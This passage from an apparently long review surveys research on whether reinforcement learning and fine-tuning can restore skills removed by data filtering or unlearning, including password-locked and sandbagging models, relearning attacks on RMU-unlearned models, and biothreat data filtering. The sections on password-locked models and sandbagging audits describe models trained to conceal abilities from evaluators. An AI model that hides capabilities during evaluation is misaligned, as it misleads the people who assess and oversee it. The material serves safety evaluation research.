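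Other experiments suggest that models can't always combine skills they learned separately. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on two separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but that models still mostly failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly finds that practice on combined tasks improved the separate skills more reliably than practice on the separate skills improved performance on combined tasks.

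*Select and Improve* (2026) comes closest to testing the difference between skills that are thin in the training data and skills that are absent from it. Its problems are chains of small calculations, each using the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning substantially improved performance on chains of three to five parts when the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without those two-part chains, reinforcement learning on the same longer chains brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately.

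It isn't clear why Wang and colleagues got a better result without any chains in their training. Their longer problems repeat one kind of operation, which is probably easier than joining two different skills. Their models had also been through ordinary pretraining, which must have included many other kinds of multi-step problems. If that general exposure is enough, a filter would do little to prevent this kind of recombination.

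### Starting reinforcement learning early

Applying reinforcement learning to copies of a model saved during pretraining is another way to test how much pretraining it needs. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. The copy trained on just 4 billion tokens solved about 2% of GSM8K problems with one attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%. For copies trained on 10 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone did about as well on single attempts as the usual supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

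The 18% comes from a successful run. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (Bansal, 2026), a companion post about an earlier version of the study, explains that the team trained the early copies four times with different random seeds and reported the best result. Some runs didn't improve on GSM8K at all. The post compares one of these with a run that did improve, and the reward during training looked nearly the same in both. The instability disappeared after about 10 billion tokens.

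Four billion tokens is little for a language model, but 20% of the corpus was high-quality mathematical text, so this copy had probably trained on around 800 million tokens of it. That is eight times the 100 million tokens of school problems that were enough for Zhang and colleagues' models, if their percentages count tokens. The result shows that reinforcement learning can start from a weak model, but not that it can start from a model whose corpus barely covered the subject.

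On MATH, a set of competition problems, direct reinforcement learning helped less. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A model four times as large, pretrained on the same 50 billion tokens, scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning but gained no more from it. Pretraining a model of the original size on an additional 10 billion tokens of text heavy in mathematics and reasoning made the gain substantially larger. The researchers conclude that relevant data matters more than size. They didn't try adding 10 billion tokens of unrelated text, so some of the benefit could come from longer pretraining in general.

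Bansal and colleagues also dispute the evidence for sharpening. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, accuracy rose with both one attempt and 32. When they applied it after supervised fine-tuning, accuracy rose with one attempt but fell slightly with 32. They infer that the fine-tuning causes sharpening, because the model has already trained on solutions to the same questions.

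This can't be the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues found their crossing in mathematics models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and Zhao and colleagues saw a slight fall at 64 attempts in models trained the same way. Thirty-two attempts may also be too few to reveal a crossing, since crossings often came later. But pretraining can itself include worked solutions. Zhao and colleagues put them in their pretraining corpora, and Alibaba may well have done the same. Perhaps reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a model that has already trained on many solutions to similar problems, at whatever stage, and expands the abilities of one that hasn't. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' controlled experiments, in which gains at many attempts appeared only on problems slightly beyond what pretraining had covered.

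In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts held-out human games, predicted its puzzle score after reinforcement learning very well. The prediction became more accurate with more reinforcement learning. The number of pretraining tokens affected the speed of improvement more than the number of weights did, which agrees with the finding on MATH. When the total computing budget was small, starting reinforcement learning early didn't make up for starting from a weaker model.

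More reinforcement learning kept raising scores when models had one attempt at each problem. When they had 16 attempts, it hardly improved the larger models' scores, and using the same computation for extra pretraining often helped more.

Shen and colleagues nevertheless reject pure sharpening because, on hard puzzles, training brought out moves that had been nearly absent. But they count a move as nearly absent if its probability is below 5%. A move at 4% would turn up about once in 25 attempts, so Yue and colleagues would count it as already available. Chess also makes it easier to find the right move by chance, since a position usually has only a few dozen legal moves and a random guess is right a few per cent of the time. A model that has to write out an unfamiliar procedure in words has no such minimum chance of success.

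### What a thinly covered subject could regain

If the sharpening view is right, reinforcement learning with an automatic check poses little risk of reviving a subject that a developer has completely removed from the pretraining data. The risk is greater if the filter missed some documents, though the outcome for any particular problem would be uncertain. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made the model reliable on many problems it had rarely solved before, but also increased the number it never solved. Reinforcement learning on unrelated subjects might even suppress what little the model had learned of the filtered one.

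According to the new-skill view, the missing documents matter less if the model can assemble the capability from parts. Many of those parts, such as arithmetic, planning and checking results, come from text that no filter would remove. Facts are different, and the two sides agree about them more than it seems. Wang and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning may not give a model new knowledge. Wu and colleagues included factual questions in their tests and found that training mostly preserved what the model could already answer.

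The two mechanisms could also work together. Suppose that revising a cricket target takes four arithmetic steps and a rule that the model recalls once in 1,000 attempts, having half learned it from a match report the filter missed. If the model gets each arithmetic step right half the time, it solves the problem about once in 16,000 attempts. If practice on ordinary arithmetic raises that accuracy to 90%, it solves the problem about once in 1,500 attempts, without having learned anything more about cricket. With 16 attempts per problem, about one group in 95 then contains a correct answer, up from one in 1,000. Reinforcement learning on cricket problems would now have successes to reinforce, and the rule would become more frequent along with the rest of the solution. If the filter had removed the match report too, the model would have to guess the rule, and better arithmetic would hardly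 help.

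## Hidden skills restored with few examples

When training improves a mathematics model, it's often unclear whether the model already had the skill. Some researchers avoid this problem by starting with a model known to have fully learned a skill, training it to hide the skill, and measuring how much further training is needed to restore it. They designed these experiments to test safety evaluations, because a developer who fails to bring out a dangerous ability may wrongly conclude that the model lacks it.

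### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, each model imitated a much weaker one. For instance, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights wrote code like the far smaller Pythia-1B. Because the researchers could measure a model's score with the password, they knew how much ability they were trying to recover without it.

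In programming and competition mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than 4. Recovery on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a complete solution is more informative than the letter of a correct option, and harder to memorise. A choice among four options conveys at most two bits of information.

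Poor demonstrations were less effective, no matter how many were used. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, which made many mistakes, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often remained well short of their hidden ability.

Restoring one hidden skill also tended to restore others. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored the other branches, and fine-tuning on skills locked with one password sometimes restored skills locked with another. But demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked did little to restore hidden skills.

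Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without any demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining bugs, provided the weak model's initial answers were good enough. It did worse in competition mathematics, where a model imitating Pythia-1B rarely found a correct solution to reinforce. It didn't work at all on a model locked into producing random tokens.

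The password showed that the skill was intact in all these cases, including the failures, so if reinforcement learning fails to improve a filtered model, that doesn't prove the filter removed the knowledge. The successes may also have been easier than real ones would be. Greenblatt and colleagues had first trained the weak models to imitate the strong ones, which gave reinforcement learning some signal, and they warn that a naturally hidden skill might provide none.

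### Stronger locks and honest models

A lock added after pretraining may be unusually shallow. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models on sequences of simple functions, adding the lock to some from the start of training and to others later. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but the amount was still small.

Hofstätter and colleagues followed up this work in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes one of their models as "circuit-broken", in addition to the password-locked ones. Circuit breaking disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen inputs, rather than only teaching it to give worse answers. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), only fine-tuning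 recovered the hidden skill when that skill was programming.

That paper's own method adjusts a model's internal activity directly. It recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden performance on WMDP questions in two of the password-locked Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, but only 44% in a Gemma model. How well a skill stays hidden therefore depends on the model and the recovery method as well as the lock.

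An evaluator usually has no password and doesn't know whether anything is hidden. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested how well people can detect sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test, under these conditions. One team prepared five models, two of which hid skills, and another team tried to identify those two. The second team classified one of the five models correctly without training any of them, and two when it could train them.

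Training on one correct demonstration of the task restored the full hidden performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a jump in performance didn't reveal which models were sandbagging. Demonstrations of tasks on which the models were not sandbagging failed to restore the hidden skills, much as Greenblatt and colleagues had found. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons. Both of their sandbagging models also came from the same Llama model.

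### One problem, more than a million attempts

Reinforcement learning can also work with very few examples when nobody has deliberately hidden the skill. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on a single problem raised its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

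The model can't have learned competition mathematics from one answer. Another problem that worked well was to find wind speed from the wind's pressure on a sail. Before training, the model usually got every step right except the last, a cube root. It gave the correct value, about 12.7, in 57.8% of attempts. It gave the answer key's value, 12.8, in only 6.3%, so about two in five groups of eight attempts would have included a rewarded answer. Training on just one problem raised accuracy on MATH500 by 30 points or more for nearly every problem the researchers tried. The exceptions were problems on which the model rarely earned a reward.

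"One example" here means one problem, which the model attempted 1,024 times at each training step, or about 1.4 million times over 1,400 steps. A single demonstration for a password-locked model is much less training, so the two counts aren't comparable.

Wang, Yang and colleagues found that much of the gain from training on some math problems came from correcting the format of the model's answers, not from better mathematics. The same was true of training on the full set. Training that only encouraged more varied output, with no reward for correct answers, raised accuracy by 27.4 points.

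The result also depends on the model and the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on one example worked only where the model was already strong at that kind of task. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports gains in subjects far from mathematics but attributes them more to better general reasoning than to knowledge of those subjects.

### Rewards assigned by coin toss

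In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on rewards assigned at random, which carry no information about whether an answer is correct. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained on correct rewards.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, given the question and the training so far, a random reward carries no information about which answers are correct. Whatever the model gained must have come from abilities it already had, together with cues in the prompts.

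Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping, a detail of GRPO that limits how far an update can move each token's probability. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, work through an example with a limit of 20% either way. Under random rewards, the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel out within these limits, but clipping leaves a net push back once the probability moves outside them.

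- A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. It can cross either one, so it stays roughly where it was.
- A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit ever applies, so the net push is upwards.

Training therefore makes the model's most likely choices even more likely. Before training, the Qwen model wrote out its reasoning as code, without running it, in 65% of its answers. Training with random rewards raised this to more than 90%, and this model's answers tended to be better when it reasoned in code.

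Other models often gained nothing. Shao and colleagues report this for Llama and OLMo models, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same split with rewards for incorrect answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) found that even in the Qwen model, the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent competition.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues think the Qwen model had memorised the test. They showed it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed 54.6% of them word for word. Llama completed 3.8%, and neither model completed any from a newer set of problems. They then generated arithmetic problems that no corpus could have contained. Correct rewards produced steady improvement on these, but random rewards didn't. In reply, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that researchers have found this contamination only in the problems used for testing.

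Memorisation can't explain every case, because Mao and colleagues obtained gains from random rewards on newly generated problems. They trained copies of OLMo-2, a model family in which others had found little effect, saved at different points in its development. Random rewards raised the accuracy of a copy from early in mid-training by 26.8 points on average, but four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. Across twelve copies from mid-training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8.

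Another test replaced the questions with random tokens. A copy that started at 20.5% reached 68.5% in its best run when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Without that instruction, no run rose above 23%. Naming the kind of task was apparently enough to bring out skills the model had but wasn't using well.

Whether the Qwen model was remembering solutions or reasoning in code matters less for data filtering, because it learned to do both before the reinforcement learning began, and random rewards were enough to bring out these abilities. Leaked test problems are a kind of residue, but nobody outside Alibaba knows how often they appeared in the corpus. The result therefore doesn't show how little residue would be enough for reinforcement learning to restore a skill.

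### What the number of examples can reveal

If a model's skill is hidden but intact, a few good examples will usually restore it. The same is probably true when a developer tries to make a model unlearn a subject but only suppresses the knowledge. A few examples may not be enough for a model that never learned the subject, and the experiments on locked models didn't test this.

There is good reason to expect otherwise when the subject consists of separate facts. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) compares learning such a subject to collecting a set of coupons. If there are *n* facts and each example contains one at random, a learner needs about *n* log *n* examples on average to see them all. For 1,000 facts, that is roughly 7,500 examples.

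So can the number of examples show which kind of model a developer has? Roughly, yes, but Donoway and colleagues argue that the amount of information is a better measure than the number of examples. They go through the training examples in order and record how badly the model predicts each answer just before training on it. They call their measure excess description length:

excess description length = total prediction error on the *n* training answers − *n* × average error of the finished model on new examples

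Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, starting with an error of 10 bits and finishing with an average error of 1 bit. The first drops to 1 bit after a single example, so its total error is 109 bits. That is an excess of 9 over the 100 bits it would have totaled with an error of 1 bit throughout. The second improves steadily over the whole set, so its total is 550 bits and its excess is 450. Both end up equally good, but the second needed fifty times as much information from the examples.

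One example can be enough for the first model because the example only has to select among things the model can already do. Donoway and colleagues note that "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both reasonable responses to "What is 2 + 2?", and a single demonstration shows which kind to give.

*Bits That Count* applies this measure to real models and finds that bringing out an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* supports this with its finding that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights in a model recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold 200 bytes, far too little to store a complex skill.

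Needing many examples doesn't prove that a skill is missing. The locked models needed a few hundred for MMLU although their knowledge was intact, and no number of poor demonstrations was enough. A skill that appears after a few examples wasn't necessarily hidden either, since they may have taught the model only the right format. Donoway and colleagues advise measuring error only on the answer, not on the wording around it. Their analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how to count a million attempts at one problem.

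A model's score before training is also a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning will improve it. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, two copies of OLMo-2 each solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. Nobody had hidden a skill in either copy, so skills evidently vary in how easily training can bring them out, with no sharp line between present and absent. A thinly learned subject would probably fall somewhere in that range, but the locked models can't show where, because researchers built them from models that had learned the skill well.

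Related knowledge makes the number of examples even harder to interpret. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, cut the information it needed for a new task by a factor of 10 to 100. A filtered model still knows most general biology, so it might learn the missing subject from fairly few examples, perhaps just those in its prompt, even if the filter missed nothing. To attribute fast learning to material the filter missed, a developer would have to compare the model with one that had the same general knowledge but had certainly never trained on the subject.

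## Unlearned knowledge that returns

Pretraining a model again without a subject is expensive, so developers sometimes try to make a finished model forget it instead. Researchers call this unlearning. It has the same aim as filtering, but the model has already learned the subject in full, so the developer has to remove that knowledge without damaging the model's other knowledge.

Researchers most often use representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) as the standard of comparison. Li and colleagues published it with the WMDP questions. Each layer of a language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called representations, which later layers use to predict the next token. RMU continues the model's training on two kinds of text. On text from the forget domain, the subject the model should lose, it pushes the representations in a few layers towards a random direction, so the later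 layers receive something close to noise. On text from the retain domain, everything the model should still know, it penalises any change from the original representations.

This works well by ordinary tests. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to a Llama 3 model in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. The model's score on WMDP-Bio fell from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give, while its score on MMLU, the general academic exam, fell only from 64% to 59%. But RMU may have only suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

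### Retraining on some facts, testing on others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines a fact as removed if the weights after unlearning would have been the same, apart from random variation in training, had the fact been different and the model learned that version instead. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the weights after unlearning would still differ predictably had the year been 1949, they still contain information about the year.

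Nobody can check directly whether unlearning removed facts from a model or only made the model stop using them, so Deeb and Roger devised a practical test. They take a set of facts that a model has supposedly unlearned, retrain the model on most of them, and then ask it about the others. If unlearning only made the model stop using facts of this kind, retraining on some of them should bring back the rest.

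Retraining a model on some facts and testing it on others can reveal remaining knowledge only if the facts are independent, meaning that nobody could work out one from the others. Suppose the retraining facts included the year a war began, and a test question was about the year of its first battle. A model that had lost both facts could infer the second from the first, so its correct answer would reflect new learning. With independent facts, a score well above guessing has to come from information already in the weights.

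The main experiments used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and questions on three kinds of fact from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU subjects grouped to have little in common, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each run retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. Deeb and Roger tried RMU and two other unlearning methods, one that makes the unwanted text less probable and one that trains the model on wrong answers.

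None of the methods removed much knowledge. After retraining, the unlearned models scored at least 88% as high on the test questions as the original model did after the same retraining. This slightly overstates the recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70%, for example, an unlearned model would score about 62%, which is 81% of the original's margin over guessing. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, retraining restored high accuracy on the years of events.

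Deeb and Roger used the birth years of invented people as a control. A model that had never learned any of these birth years scored at most 31.2% on the test questions after retraining on the other birth years, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the retraining taught it almost nothing about the facts in the test. When they taught a model the birth years by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, RMU again left most of the knowledge recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. They suspect that knowledge from a late fine-tuning stage is more superficial and easier to erase. If so, tests that use such knowledge make unlearning look more effective than it is.

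Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect knowledge that was certainly present. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. Failing to recover anything would be less informative, because an unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, where retraining on other facts wouldn't reach it.

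### How long unlearning lasts

Che and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on the same Llama 3 model. The unlearned versions scored between 24% and 32% on WMDP-Bio. The researchers then altered each model in several ways and recorded its highest score. Short further training was especially effective. RMU's score rose from 26% to 57%. Six other methods ended between 64% and 71%, close to the original model's 70%. No training run used more than 16 updates or 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single update could raise the score by more than 25 points.

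Some of this training used biology papers, so the models could in principle have learned from them, a possibility Deeb and Roger's design rules out. But 128 examples could hardly teach a model most of a subject.

The exception was a model treated with a method designed to resist retraining, which reached only 36%. That method had also badly damaged the model, which scored 1.2 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) similarly found, using a newer Llama model, that the version treated with RMU regained about 27 points after modest retraining, while some versions seemed resistant only because their general abilities had collapsed.

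Unlearning has improved somewhat since then. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a component to RMU that reduces how much knowledge returns, both on WMDP-Bio and on questions about the years in which events happened. But a review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), concludes that dozens of steps of further training still consistently undo the best methods. It suggests that building resistance during pretraining might be more effective.

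Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested suppression throughout pretraining, using medicine as a proxy domain. They pretrained models on a filtered corpus and, at regular intervals, added an update that made some of the removed medical documents less probable. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion weights, a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens. Applying RMU to that model after pretraining raised this to 0.15 million, and suppression throughout pretraining raised it to 2.09 million. That is a large improvement, about twenty times the amount for filtering alone, but it is only about a ten-thousandth of the model's original training data. Rathi and Radford found that RMU without filtering is less durable than filtering.

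These counts measure how long a safeguard lasts, not how much knowledge remains. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that two models can give identical answers and contain the same information, yet relearn at different speeds, because speed also depends on how the weights respond to training. A developer therefore can't take slow relearning as proof that the knowledge was removed, or count on removal to make relearning slow.

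### Relearning a first language

Relearning speed is easier to interpret when researchers can compare it with how fast a model learns the subject for the first time. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with speech recognition models. The experiment was designed to imitate the experience of people adopted abroad as young children, who typically lose their first language. Korean-born adoptees in Sweden and the Netherlands have nevertheless relearned Korean sound distinctions unusually fast.

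In the main example, researchers trained a model on German until it got about 14% of words wrong, then switched abruptly to French. Within 4,000 updates, the model appeared to have lost its German. Its accuracy at predicting the next token of German speech had fallen to 25.9%, about the same as when the researchers replaced the audio with shuffled input (25.4%). It ended up performing about as well in French as a model trained only on French.

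When the researchers trained the model on German again, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer updates than the French-only model. It also needed 12.8% fewer than a model that had switched from English to French, so most of the advantage came from early practice with German specifically. The traces were mainly in the lowest layers, which process basic features of sound. Swapping these layers between the German-French and French-only models consistently reduced the difference in learning speed more than swapping any other group of layers.

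Plantinga and colleagues needed the French-only model to tell how much of the fast relearning was due to earlier exposure to German. If a model never trained on German needs 1,000 updates to learn it, the model that lost its German needs about 857. Both learn fairly quickly because they can already transcribe French, and the traces of German account only for the 143-update difference.

When a filtered model learns virology quickly, the experiment needs the same kind of control. Comparing the model with an unfiltered one shows how much the filter achieved. Measuring the effect of the virology documents the filter missed requires a comparison with a model trained on the same corpus with no virology in it.

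The 14% is not a reliable estimate for filtered models. The speech models learned the language they later lost from a collection of about 1,000 hours of recordings, whereas a filter might leave only scattered documents. Plantinga and colleagues also expect higher-level knowledge such as grammar to leave weaker traces than sounds do, and facts about viruses are probably more like grammar.

Other comparisons with never-exposed models have mixed results. *UNO* (2025) reports that image generators regained less after unlearning certain handwritten digits than models trained without those digits, but regained more than their controls after unlearning certain faces. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), models that had unlearned material through two of the methods recovered sooner than models retrained without it, while a model that used another method didn't recover within the training allowed. So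 unlearning sometimes leaves traces that help relearning and sometimes creates an obstacle that a model never trained on the subject wouldn't have.

The control model also has to be trained without the subject at every stage, not only the last. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that even models retrained without the forgotten data could regain much of their accuracy on it, because they still had features from an earlier pretraining stage.

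### Reinventing algorithms

Arbitrary facts, such as the invented birthdays, can return only from the weights or from new information, but a model might be able to work out an algorithm again from scratch. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested this with ten well-known algorithms. They made a model unlearn one of them and then gave it a problem that the algorithm solves.

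Their unlearning method used reinforcement learning. The model answered questions about the algorithm and earned a reward if its answer was readable, revealed nothing about it and didn't garble the algorithm's name. At first, answers typically earned no reward, so there was little to reinforce, and the researchers first had to fine-tune the model on examples of refusals. After unlearning, the most successful of the three models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, revealed nothing in 99.8% of its answers to test questions. It lost about 5 points on a programming test and 4 on a mathematics test.

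The model then had to write a program that passed every test within limits on time and memory, so a correct but slow method failed. After a failed submission, the same model diagnosed the error and tried again. It was given either no hint beyond the task description, a general hint about the approach, or a step-by-step explanation. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded. The figures for the original model come from a later version of the study, so comparisons with it are approximate.

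| Algorithm | Purpose | Original, no hint | Unlearned, no hint | Unlearned, general hint | Unlearned, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | List binary codes that change one digit at a time | 98.4 | 70.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Euclidean | Find the greatest common divisor | 100.0 | 64.8 | 97.7 | 100.0 |
| Floyd-Warshall | Find shortest routes between all points | 74.2 | 44.5 | 80.5 | 100.0 |
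| Dijkstra | Find shortest routes from one point | 100.0 | 22.7 | 83.6 | 98.4 |
| Bellman-Ford | The same, with negative distances allowed | 86.7 | 15.6 | 64.8 | 92.2 |
| Moore Vote | Find the majority item in a list | 96.1 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
| KMP | Find a word in a text | 100.0 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 18.0 |
| Prim | Connect all points at the lowest cost | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Manacher | Find the longest palindrome | 94.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
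| Strassen | Multiply large matrices quickly | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On average, this model succeeded in 21.8% of attempts with no hint, 48.5% with a general hint and 80.9% with a step-by-step one. Under the same three conditions, Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning averaged 3.9%, 15.6% and 26.5%, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 0.2%, 9.2% and 30.6%. Ministral sometimes succeeded where the stronger model never did. For example, Ministral reinvented Prim's algorithm in 19.5% of attempts with no hint.

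Removing the self-diagnosis lowered the first model's average with no hint from 21.8% to 9.5%, and its attempts grew shorter as it stopped exploring. Diagnoses from a much larger model raised the average to 34.8%, but that model had unlearned nothing, so some of its knowledge may have leaked into the feedback.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the model on a problem while it was trying to solve it. The reward was higher for faster correct programs and zero for wrong ones. With the step-by-step hint, the model wrote correct programs for five of the eight versions of the Strassen's algorithm problem, up from none before training. It still wrote no correct programs for Moore Vote with no hint or for Manacher with a general hint. On KMP with no hint and Prim with a general hint, its programs were already correct but too slow, and training made them 15% to 20%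 faster.

The Strassen result is less impressive than it sounds, because the hint listed the seven multiplications the method depends on. Reinforcement learning helped the model carry out a procedure it had been given. The failure on Moore Vote may be more informative. A general hint raised the model's success on that problem from zero to 87.5%, so the model apparently lacked only one idea. Reinforcement learning didn't supply that idea because it had no correct attempt to build on.

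### Reasoning or leftover knowledge

Some evidence suggests that the models really did work out the algorithms. In one successful attempt at Dijkstra's algorithm, the model started with approaches that were too slow, corrected several mistakes, and reached the right one by the eleventh round. The model also often found algorithms when the problem left few other possibilities and rarely found those that depend on a counterintuitive trick, as would be expected if it were working them out. It could still reinvent the same algorithms after a further training stage intended to make the unlearning more robust.

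But the unlearning rewarded answers that revealed nothing, and a model can earn that reward whether it loses an algorithm or only hides it. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that hiding is more likely, although they tested other methods. The effect of the hints fits both explanations, since a hint can guide reasoning or prompt recall. Zhao, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that leftover knowledge may have influenced the results.

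The failures are ambiguous too, because an unlearned model that never finds an algorithm may still contain it. In the later version of the study, the researchers left the weights unchanged and prevented the models from writing the names of algorithms. Qwen3-4B-Thinking still solved the Dijkstra problem in 93% of attempts, but its success rate fell from 94.5% to 18% on Manacher and from 69.5% to zero on Stoer-Wagner, an algorithm for splitting a network. The knowledge was still in the weights, but the model apparently relied on the name to retrieve it. Unlearning did more than block names, though, since the model solved KMP 99.2% of the time with names blocked and never after unlearning.

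The experiment could overstate how much a filtered model would rediscover, because each model unlearned only one algorithm. A model that had unlearned Dijkstra's algorithm still had Prim's, which also grows a network by repeatedly adding the nearest point and differs mainly in how it measures "nearest". A filter that removed the whole subject would remove those close relatives too. The experiment could also understate rediscovery, because training a model to reveal nothing about an algorithm may steer it away from the right answer even when its reasoning leads there. The models were also small, and a stronger one would presumably rediscover more.

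Leftover knowledge probably explains some of the successes, but the study can't show how many. To find out, researchers would have to pretrain a model on data without the algorithm, which Zhao, Luo and colleagues considered too expensive.

### What a model could work out

How much of a filtered subject a model could recover by reasoning depends on the subject's content. Euclid's algorithm can in principle be derived from the definition of a greatest common divisor, and a model can test its ideas on small numbers, so removing every description of the algorithm from the corpus makes it harder to find but not impossible. Strassen's method for multiplying matrices also follows from the rules of arithmetic, but nobody found it until 1969, so a model may still fail to find something that is derivable in principle.

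Reasoning can narrow down most real facts, unlike the birth year of an invented person. Deeb and Roger point out that general knowledge rules out the World Health Organization being a million years old, but doesn't settle whether it dates from 1948 or 1949. Similarly, someone who knows that large mammals tend to have long pregnancies could guess that an elephant's lasts more than a year, but the actual figure, about 22 months, comes from observation.

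Experimental fields contain many facts like this, as Thinking Machines argues of biology. But general knowledge that reduces the possibilities for each fact can reduce the possibilities for a whole procedure far more. Suppose a pottery glaze depends on five quantities, each with ten plausible values, which gives 100,000 combinations. If ordinary chemistry reduces each quantity to two plausible values, only 32 combinations remain, and a potter could try them all. Rosati and colleagues similarly argue that even if a developer filters out every harmful document, safe documents can still teach a model things that are useful for the harmful task.

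Reinforcement learning needs a checker to identify correct answers. If the checker already contains the answers, training can teach even arbitrary facts. For example, a model that guesses a person's birth year from 100 possibilities will sometimes be right, and the reward then makes that answer more likely. The model learns that person's birth year but nothing about anyone else's. When nobody running the training knows the answer, the reward has to come from an experiment.

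A test of whether reinforcement learning has revived filtered knowledge needs questions that are independent of the ones used in training, as in Deeb and Roger's test. Some of the original WMDP questions test skills and others rely on the same information, so Deeb and Roger had to make their own version. If a model trained on some of the original questions improves on the rest, it may have recovered lost knowledge, but it may also have learned the answers from the rewards or become better at reasoning.

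## A language model trained without biothreat-related text

Researchers can avoid leftover knowledge by leaving the subject out of pretraining. Zhao, Luo and colleagues thought this too expensive for their algorithms, but O'Brien and colleagues did it for biology related to biological weapons. They trained several language models that differed only in how strictly a filter had removed such text, then measured what each model knew and how well its lack of knowledge persisted through further training.

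The main models had no instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and the team did not test reinforcement learning. The study therefore shows what a model retains after its training data is filtered, but not whether reinforcement learning could build on it.

### The filter and the unfiltered twin

The corpus contained 500 billion tokens of web text, in about 410 million documents, and another 50 billion tokens for mid-training. Half of the mid-training text came from the web, and the rest was mostly academic papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer material. The filter targeted the kind of knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests.

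The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from scientific papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the corpus, and about 92% of the web documents passed this way. In the second stage, a small classifier scores the remaining documents on their overall content, so a news story that mentions two of the terms can stay. The two stages together added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

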